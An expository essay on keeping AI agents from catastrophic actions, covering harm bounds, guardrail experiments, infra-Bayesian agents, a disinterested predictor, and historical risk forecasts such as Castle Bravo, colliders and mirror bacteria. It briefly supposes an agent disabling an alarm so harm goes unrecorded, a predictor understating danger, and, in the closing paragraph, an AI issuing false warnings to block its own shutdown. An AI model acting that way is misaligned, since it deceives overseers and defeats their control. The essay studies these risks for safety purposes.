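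Critics have a better objection. If people cared above all that no machine should ever beat a human at the board game Go, a single defeat would be a catastrophe, even though it would leave everyone's other options untouched. Defenders answer that real human goals aren't like this. But many people would say that some things, such as extreme suffering, should not happen even once, and that goal has the same form as the one in the Go example.

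*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* proposes that badly chosen goals tend to cause catastrophes because they give the agent reasons to seek power. It also lists exceptions, including an agent that values harming people as an end in itself. If most catastrophes come from power-seeking, penalizing changes in the agent's own abilities would prevent many of them and require very little information about human values.

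### A short list of agreed catastrophes

Designers might also avoid needing a full theory of values by naming only the worst outcomes. People with very different religions and politics would agree that human extinction, or the death of a billion people, is a catastrophe. The agent would not need to know the value of vases or serotonin. Krakovna's research on side effects, which she described as "minimalistic value alignment", similarly tries to avoid catastrophes without capturing everything people want.

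Several practical proposals already depend on someone defining what is unacceptable. Christiano has suggested that the people who use a system should decide which behaviour is unacceptable. The trainers of a self-driving car, for example, might accept that it sometimes crashes, but never that it deliberately conceals a crash. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives each agent an explicit set of prohibited actions. Bengio's proposal for an AI that refuses actions likely to cause serious harm needs someone to define that harm.

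The best argument for a short list is that people can agree that an outcome should be avoided without agreeing on how bad it is. In the two-lever example, an agent with *p* = 0.1 refuses lever B whenever the loss *L* is above 3. One person might put *L* at 4 and another at 4,000, and both would refuse B. But if *p* is 0.001, the agent refuses B only if *L* is above 399, so the first person would pull the lever and the second wouldn't. A list that contains only the word "extinction" therefore doesn't settle how much risk of extinction to accept.

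Someone also needs to decide the list's borderline cases. *value laden* describes a brain frozen in the hope of reviving it. By many physical measures, the brain resembles a rock more than a living person, so a program that learned the concept "person" from ordinary examples would probably exclude it. Many people would still want the program to be careful. Whether destroying 10,000 such brains counts as mass death depends on what people value and why, and examples of living people don't supply the answer.

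Christiano's approach leaves such decisions to the system's users, which works reasonably well if they bear the consequences, but everyone else would also bear the consequences of extinction.

A list handles unforeseen dangers better if it names outcomes rather than causes. "Never release this virus" covers one virus, while "Never cause human extinction" covers even a virus that nobody has imagined, as long as the agent predicts that the virus would cause extinction. If a new lever C would kill everyone, the list already forbids pulling it, and the agent only needs to predict the result.

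An outcome that nobody has imagined is harder to name. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that a list of prohibitions has to grow with an AI's power. It might start with killing people, then add imprisoning them, and later depriving them of happiness or free will. An AI that kept everyone alive but permanently sedated would obey a list that prohibited only extinction and mass death. Adding "or anything equally bad" would cover this case, but the AI would then need to know what people consider equally bad.

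A measure of lost options could help here if it counted what people can do as well as what the agent can do. Sedated people can pursue almost none of their goals, so the measure would show a huge loss even if nobody had put sedation on the list. The list would stop the agent from sacrificing a billion lives for a large enough reward, which a penalty for lost options alone might allow. Both could still miss severe suffering that ends without lasting damage, unless someone had listed it.

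## Acting on several priors at once

Even if people have settled which outcomes count as catastrophes, an agent still needs to predict which actions lead to them, and each source of predictions discussed so far can be wrong about a danger. The agent could keep many hypotheses instead of relying on one source, and act on whichever plausible hypothesis predicts the greatest danger.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate the idea with a committee. Every member has a theory that fits the available data, and one of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is safe, the member with the correct theory may be outnumbered. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true risk can't exceed it. Some members are less credible than others, so the agent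 also needs a rule for which ones it may ignore.

### How far the true theory can fall

In this scheme, *harm* is a yes-or-no variable, *H*, and a theory is a hypothesis that also gives a probability of harm for each action. Bengio and colleagues prove that for any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ:

posterior weight of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior weight

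A theory loses weight when its rivals predict the observations better. The true theory generated the observations, so its rivals can do this only by luck. The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's weight, a number that never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this number to a share price. If a share had more than a one-in-ten chance of ever rising tenfold, an investor could buy it, sell if it did, and expect a profit. This is impossible if the price never rises on average. In the same way, the true theory has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever falling below a tenth of its prior weight.

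Suppose an agent is considering an action and has three theories:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 60% |

The average forecast, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0007 + 0.0025 + 0.03, or about 3.3%. An agent that accepts risks of up to 5% would go ahead. Suppose instead that the agent acts on the worst forecast among the theories it can't rule out, the true theory has a prior weight of 0.2, and the designer sets δ at 0.1. The agent may drop only theories with a posterior weight below 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Theory 3 has a posterior weight of 0.05, so the agent must keep it. Its forecast of 60% is the worst remaining, so the agent refuses.

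The agent can't observe the 0.2, because it doesn't know which theory is true. A designer who put the figure at 0.6 would drop everything below 0.06, including theory 3, and the bound would fall from 60% to 1% without any new evidence. If the right figure was 0.2, the chance of having dropped the true theory could be as high as 30%, three times what the designer intended. The cautious imitator described earlier needs the same figure.

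If the list of theories is finite, the designer can be safe by setting the threshold for keeping a theory at the smallest prior weight on the list. This threshold falls as the list grows. If theories are weighted by description length and the true one takes 100 bits to describe, the agent has to keep every theory with a weight above about 10^−31. Some of these will predict disaster for almost anything the agent might do.

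Bengio and colleagues have a second theorem that doesn't require this number but applies when every observation is an independent draw from the same source. The true theory then eventually gains nearly all the weight, and the agent can use the forecast of whichever theory has the highest product of weight and predicted harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes, and an agent's observations aren't independent, because they depend on its earlier actions.

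In the two-lever example, the trap world keeps its prior weight *p* for as long as the agent pulls A. If the designer sets the level below *p*, the trap theory stays on the list, and because it predicts certain ruin from lever B, the agent never pulls B. This happens whether *p* is 0.1 or 0.0001. The agent is safe even if *p* is far too low, but if 0.0001 is correct, it passes up lever B in the 9,999 worlds out of 10,000 where B is harmless.

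### When nobody records the harm

Developers can use the bound without writing down a safety rule, but they need data about which situations were harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave collecting this data to future work and point out a way it could go wrong.

Two theories can disagree about whether *H* means that harm occurred or that someone recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories make identical predictions, so their relative weights don't change. If an agent disables an alarm and then causes an accident, the records show no harm. The second theory predicted this, so it gains weight, and the first, which is the one people care about, loses weight.

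A low enough cut-off keeps both theories on the list until the first failure. If the first theory also counts tampering with the alarm as harm, the agent can refuse to tamper at its first opportunity. This protection depends on somebody supplying the judgment that tampering is harmful.

### An experiment with exploding machines

To test the bound, Bengio and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with 10 arms. Each arm has a random subset of 10 possible features, some of which pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and individual rewards vary around that average. The agent can see every arm's features but doesn't know which ones pay. Its prior gives equal weight to all 1,024 possible sets of paying features.

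If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which simulates a conflict between profit and safety. A game lasts at most 25 rounds. Before each round, a *guardrail* blocks every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit, and the game ends if it blocks them all.

The guardrails differed in how they estimated the risk. One averaged the theories' forecasts, another "cheated" by using the true theory, and a third took the highest risk forecast by any theory it kept. It kept a theory if its weight was at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. Lowering α from near 1 to near 0 therefore takes it from keeping only the leading theories to keeping almost all of them.

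In 10,000 games per setting, the worst-forecast guardrail with α close to 1 rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked nearly every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. For 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives a guarantee only if α is below about 0.001, where the agent hardly plays.

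Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the worst forecast was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the worst forecast was usually too low, so the high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms.

Knowing the true theory didn't guarantee safety either. With a limit of 10% a round, even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions, because a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

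### Planning for the worst without probabilities

In the harm bound, every theory has a weight. In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, an agent can leave some of the weights out. An agent has *Knightian uncertainty* over a set of possible worlds when it declines to assign them probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent handles this by valuing each policy at the lowest expected reward it would earn in any of those worlds and picking the policy with the highest value. If the agent has no idea how likely the trap world is, lever B is worth 0 and lever A is worth 0.6, so it pulls A.

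The agent can also use partial knowledge. Suppose engineers can't estimate *p* but are sure it is at most 0.3. The worst case for lever B is then 0.7 a round, and the agent pulls B. If they can say only that *p* is at most 0.5, the worst case is 0.5, and the agent pulls A. Engineers can be right about such a limit without knowing the exact figure, so it is easier to get right than a complete description of the world. But they still have to supply the limit, and if it is wrong, the agent can fall into the trap.

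If they can't give a limit, even good evidence won't persuade the agent to pull B. With a warning lamp that is dark in 10% of trap worlds, an agent that pulls B only when the lamp is dark would average 0.54 a round across trap worlds, less than the 0.6 that lever A guarantees. Relying on a lamp that was wrong once in a million would still make the worst case slightly worse, whereas the Bayesian agent described earlier trusted a dark lamp and pulled B.

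Always assuming the worst can also make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the summer will be wet or dry, and a coin is about to be tossed. On tails, it gets 1 if the summer is wet and 0 if it is dry. On heads, it can either take 0.4 or bet on a dry summer, which gives it 1 if the summer is dry and 0 if it is wet. Before the toss, a simple worst-case agent would plan to bet, because that plan is worth 0.5 on average in either kind of summer, while planning to take the 0.4 is worth only 0.2 if the summer is dry. But after the coin lands on heads, the worst case for the bet is 0, so the agent would take the 0.4 instead.

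Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this change of mind. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps a record of what it would have earned in them and adds this to its later calculations. In the example, it remembers that tails would have earned it 0.5 on average in a wet summer, so it still values the bet at 0.5 and goes through with it.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for problems where the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. This is the agent from their experiment with the −1,000 reward that planned for the worse of two kinds of world. It had an ordinary prior over which arm gave more reward, but did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

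| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | Regret in the worst 5% of runs (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on a risky world | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on a risky world | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on a risky world | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

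In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the Bayesian agent with the right prior, although it had no information about how common risky worlds were. Adding random exploration by Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 0.4 each time it pulled the worse arm. Its regret of 39.6 means it did so 99 times. It behaved much like a Bayesian agent with a very pessimistic prior, and its caution led to the same loss.

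The agent can handle only a few hypotheses and outcomes so far, and it can't plan several steps ahead. The −1,000 reward didn't end the run, so the experiment didn't include a true trap.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

An agent that consults many theories depends on whatever computes their forecasts. If that system has goals of its own, it could understate a danger to get an action approved. LawZero designed the predictor mentioned earlier to have no such goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes how the system would work:

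1. A program labels each item in the training data. Measurements and proofs count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody made a claim, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward".
2. The predictor learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given these records. It treats the truth of each claim as something to work out, so it can learn from people's writing without adopting their opinions or aims.
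3. Nothing in training rewards or penalises the predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. Developers can't choose between versions on that basis either.
4. Separate code decides which answers to release. It asks the predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

Unlike the harm bound, the last step uses a single forecast that averages over the theories, which is 3.3% in the example with three theories. If withholding the answer carried a 0.1% risk of harm, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 34, so a fairly strict threshold would still block the answer.

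LawZero expects the predictor to serve mainly as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do.

The researchers argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. A serious harm would usually require many wrong safety judgments that all point the same way. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If each wrong approval had a 1% chance and they were all independent, the probability of the whole pattern would be 10^−20,000. The researchers stress that the figures are only illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence:

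chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. The researchers give reasons for expecting both to be small, chiefly that training contains no signal pointing towards harmful outcomes.

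The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes due to a lack of data. Honest mistakes can also produce a consistent pattern of errors, however. If the data make a harmful style of conversation look harmless, the predictor may wrongly approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason.

The main limit on the guarantee is that it measures safety against the ideal posterior, meaning the probabilities that perfect reasoning would produce from the prior and the data. Even the definition of a dangerous predictor uses that posterior's estimate of harm. The researchers acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. If nothing in the records suggests that lever C is a trap, a perfectly honest predictor will report that C is probably safe.

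The researchers also assume that many individually acceptable answers won't add up to an unacceptable risk. Designers must also define the harmful event. The researchers concede that a definition able to withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their own definition can be less robust because the predictor is never trained to avoid the event, and the definition only determines what the guardrail blocks.

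### Checking that the truth is on the list

The harm bound requires the true theory to have some prior weight, and LawZero's argument also assumes that a correct model of the world is among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when the true theory is missing, using the example of a fair coin that causes an accident whenever it lands on tails. The agent has only two theories, that tails comes up 25% of the time and that it comes up 75% of the time. Each toss changes the odds between them by a factor of three.

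After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for heads is not unusual, and it would give the 25% theory about 10^47 times the weight of the 75% theory. The agent then drops the 75% theory and estimates the risk at 25%, half its true value. More tosses don't help, because the odds keep swinging between the two extremes forever.

More computing power doesn't help either. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), Bengio cites as an advantage that the approach's estimates improve with computing power, whereas most catastrophe scenarios get worse as AI becomes more powerful. But more computing power only brings the estimates closer to the ideal posterior, which leaves out the truth if the prior did.

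Critics therefore argue that the guarantee is circular. Relying on it requires checking that the list contains a theory accurate enough to predict harm. For a system that works in the open world, that amounts to checking that the system understands every relevant danger, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. This version of the objection comes from *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft that the web forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-written text, so it carries no authority. But researchers in the field concede much of it. Aryal and colleagues think that no workable list can be complete. In a forum post with the same title as the paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's authors agreed that the hard part is obtaining the system that computes the posterior.

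The draft also gives the best reply, that the theorem replaces a vague worry with a precise list of what is missing. Before, someone could say only that an AI's view of the world might be wrong. Now researchers can work separately on whether the truth has any weight, how much it has, how to define harm, and how errors in the estimates affect the bound. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, much as people imagine what might go wrong without modelling everything else.

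The requirement is also stricter than necessary for the guardrail. Even a false theory is enough for the bound to hold, if it is still on the list and predicts at least as much harm as the true one. For example, the crude theory that every unfamiliar lever is a trap would give a valid bound for lever C in any world. But the theory would lose weight each time somebody tried an unfamiliar lever without harm, so the agent might drop it before a real trap appeared. As long as the agent kept the theory, the agent would refuse lever C even if C were harmless.

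## Dangers that no person has met

An agent's list of theories can include a danger that nobody has experienced only if a person or computer works it out beforehand. People have tried to do this several times before doing something new. The table shows what they reasoned from in four cases.

| Possible danger | What people reasoned from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb ignites the atmosphere | Known physical laws, with pessimistic guesses for unmeasured quantities | The bombs exploded and the air did not burn |
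| A hydrogen bomb exceeds its planned strength (Castle Bravo, 1954) | Calculations for a new kind of fuel | The explosion was about twice as strong as predicted |
| A particle collider destroys the Earth | Known physical laws, and natural collisions in space | Two colliders ran for years without a disaster |
| Mirror-image bacteria spread out of control | Known biology, and an analogy with invasive species | Nobody has made such bacteria |

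### Setting fire to the air

Some physicists developing the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

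Such a fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Hot electrons quickly radiate energy away, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent. Three of the project's scientists, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, compared the gains and losses in a 1946 report. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but only a bomb far larger than those then under consideration could have produced such heat.

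Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately assumed the worst, much like an agent that acts on the most dangerous theory it can't rule out. Such an agent may end up refusing everything, but the laws of physics limited how bad the three physicists' worst case could be. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

### A test that exceeded its forecast

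On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a new type of fuel at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The usual explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, which made up part of the fuel, as if it would contribute almost nothing, but Bates and Chadwick (2024) call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Modern simulations at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own programs. The usual explanation seems plausible because physicists' estimate of how readily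 lithium-7 produces tritium, a fuel for fusion, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme pressure, and think the full reason may never be known. The designers' forecast was wrong, and for decades the accepted explanation of their error was probably wrong too. Anyone who used that explanation to improve later forecasts would probably have corrected the wrong part of the calculations.

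### Experiments that nature has already run

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create a black hole, trigger a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread across the universe, or make a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind.

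Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on known physics in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They wrote that a dangerous strangelet would have to meet four conditions, each of which experts consider unlikely. They also pointed out that *cosmic rays*, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times, at energies comparable to those of an earlier, less powerful accelerator, without destroying the Moon.

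Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, made a similar calculation for the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Including collisions with every star in the visible universe raises the total to about 10^31 programmes.

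These natural experiments differ from the artificial ones in a way that could matter. Whatever a cosmic ray creates on hitting the Earth keeps moving fast and might fly straight through, whereas a collider can create slow particles that stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore also argue that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth even if it started fast, and that a neutral one might escape the Earth but not a white dwarf or a neutron star. These stars are far denser than the Earth and have survived for a very long time.

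The Moon's survival is also evidence about RHIC only if we assume that collisions between iron nuclei resemble those between gold nuclei at RHIC. Critics avoided the lunar evidence by supposing that strangelets form only when gold hits gold, at RHIC's energy or above, and are produced at rest. Jaffe and colleagues found this far-fetched and wrote, "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". As with the warning lamp in the two-lever example, safe observations are informative only to someone whose prior connects them to the danger.

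### Bacteria that nature has never made

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating *mirror bacteria*, which have never existed in nature. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. Evolution works in small steps and couldn't reverse them all at once, so the Earth's long survival is no evidence that such bacteria are safe.

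Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, reasoned from ordinary biology instead:

- Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares them for recognition, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
- Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror version could too.
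- The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

They inferred from this that mirror bacteria might spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies and cause lethal infections in many plants and animals, including humans. The Australian crocodiles that ate cane toads had no comparable way to predict how a new species would affect them.

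The forecast is uncertain. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) notes that some immune defences depend less on handedness and might still respond, and that nobody knows whether immune cells could swallow and kill mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues think that creating mirror bacteria is at least a decade away. They still recommend against it unless strong evidence of safety emerges, partly because scientists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. Having those other means is like having a lever A whose reward is almost as high as lever B's. If A gave 0.95 a round instead of 0.6, an agent maximising expected reward would refuse B whenever *p* was above 0.05.

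Most of the group were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They had reasons to resist the argument, so their change of mind is some evidence that it is persuasive on its merits. According to an article in Think Global Health, other researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a similar statement. But nobody had encountered a mirror bacterium in 2024, and the group could foresee the danger only because they already knew about infection and invasive species. A danger with no familiar parts would be much harder to foresee.

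### When the safety argument is wrong

An argument that a disaster is very unlikely may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument is sound*. The full risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. It looks solid, so we give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, we put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. The case where the report is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

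This could reverse a decision about the levers. If a trap gives a reward of −999,999 a round, an agent should pull B only when *p* is below 0.4 in a million. The agent would pull B if it accepted the report's figure, but not if it used the formula.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. One paper behind the RHIC safety case needed about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the paper's estimated risk of under two in a billion a year.

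Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the LHC review, once spoke of much lower odds for a black-hole disaster, below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). An estimate that low means little unless the argument behind it is about equally unlikely to be wrong.

Critics could object that the formula forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. The reply is sensible, but it requires someone to judge which mechanisms are plausible. Someone must also judge the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what number to use for it. The formula shows how much depends on this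 number but doesn't provide it.

Adding independent arguments helps more than making a single argument look more precise. The case for the LHC's safety rested on three arguments: any black holes it made should evaporate, any that didn't should keep an electric charge, and the survival of dense stars suggests that even neutral ones are harmless. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a billion. If they shared a mistaken assumption, the chance could be far higher.

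Ord and colleagues' own examples show how hard it is to find errors. They blamed the Castle Bravo miscalculation on lithium-7, an explanation that Bates and Chadwick now reject. They also described a flaw in the RHIC safety case that nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Whether this was a flaw is now disputed.

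### What survivors can learn from survival

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that history makes disasters that can kill everyone look rarer than they are. Suppose giant volcanic eruptions struck 100 of 200 Earth-like planets and killed everyone on 90. Of the 110 planets that still had people, only 10 would have had an eruption. Survivors who took this one-in-eleven frequency as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, since eruptions struck half the planets.

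The factor grows as disasters become deadlier. If an eruption always killed everyone, no survivor would find one in the past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the risk from events certain to cause human extinction. They call the range of disasters that survivors can't observe the *anthropic shadow*.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence of survival. People are much more likely to survive for a long time if disasters are rare. Suppose a planet's record shows one eruption in 11 periods, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. We can compare two possible rates, one eruption every two periods and one every 11.

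| | One eruption every 2 periods | One eruption every 11 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Among survivors, a record of one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate. But survival is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate, so the evidence as a whole favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Survivors would reach the same result just by counting eruptions.

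Thomas adds a thought experiment about Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there are no eruptions. Jill studies Earth's past and finds the same record as Jack. Unlike Jack, she could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. But they have the same relevant evidence, so they should reach the same estimate.

Part of this reply depends on an unsettled question about probability. Some philosophers think people should reason as if they didn't yet know who they were, which would make the number of people who ever live affect the odds. Thomas argues that ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on this, but accepts that others disagree. I find no comparable weakness in the arithmetic.

 

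The dispute makes only a modest difference for colliders. Tegmark and Bostrom's method implies that disasters such as a collapse of empty space typically occur at least 2.5 billion years apart, while the simple calculation that Thomas defends gives at least 4.5 billion years.

Even if Thomas is right, a record of survival is evidence only about dangers that had a chance to occur. Those include asteroids, volcanoes and anything a cosmic ray could set off, but not mirror bacteria or a lever C that appeared this morning.

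### Forecasts from systems that know more than people

People made all of these forecasts. AI systems now find mathematical results that people had looked for without success, so agents can increasingly propose actions whose dangers no person has considered. People also use AI systems to check work. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti*, a November 2026 paper in theoretical computer science, discloses that Claude Fable 5.2 and ChatGPT Astra 6 helped check and review its results and draft its text.

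Some human knowledge applies to actions that nobody has tried. Because energy is conserved, a device containing one kilogram of matter can't release more than about 21 megatons from that matter, whoever or whatever designed it. This limit rules out many feared outcomes without anyone having to list the possible designs. But it covers only what the device itself contains, and the surroundings can supply fuel as well. In the feared atmospheric fire, the bomb would only have ignited the air. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but if it and its descendants divided every hour with nothing to stop them, they would weigh about a gram after 40 hours and a tonne after 60.

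People also know that they can live only within narrow ranges of temperature, air composition and radiation. An agent could refuse any action it expects to push these outside the safe range, even if nobody has imagined the cause. Like a list of forbidden outcomes, this still requires the agent to predict the effect.

Accident records, a human sense of similarity, advisors' experience and imitation of careful people all depend on situations that people have already met, so they can fail when something unprecedented happens.

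An agent that foresees a danger people missed could still warn them, and a forecast can be easier to check than to make. Adamala and colleagues' warning persuaded sceptics partly because specialists could separately examine its claims about nutrients, antibodies and viruses. Similarly, if an AI warned that lever C was a trap because its handle was connected to a mains cable, an electrician could test the handle without pulling it.

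Reassurance is harder to check than a warning, because to confirm that C is safe, people must be convinced that the AI hasn't overlooked any way for C to be dangerous. Suppose the AI puts the risk at one in a billion, but people can establish only that the chance of a flaw in its argument is at most one in a thousand. If a flawed argument would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the formula again gives them a risk of about one in a million. A more capable AI might be justified in its lower estimate, but people can't use that estimate until they have better grounds for trusting the argument.

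A second AI could check the first. If each misses one flaw in ten and their errors are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model, or learned from the same data, they may miss the same flaws, so the second check may add little. The new account of Castle Bravo is more convincing because two laboratories reached it with different programs.

People might reasonably act on warnings they can't fully confirm, because a false warning would lose them only the benefit of lever C, while a false reassurance could lose them everything. The recommendation not to create mirror bacteria follows this reasoning. But a system with goals of its own could exploit such a policy by warning against anything that conflicted with those goals, including an attempt to switch it off. People would then have to judge whether the danger was real, and where no small and survivable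 test exists, they would have to rely on the argument alone.
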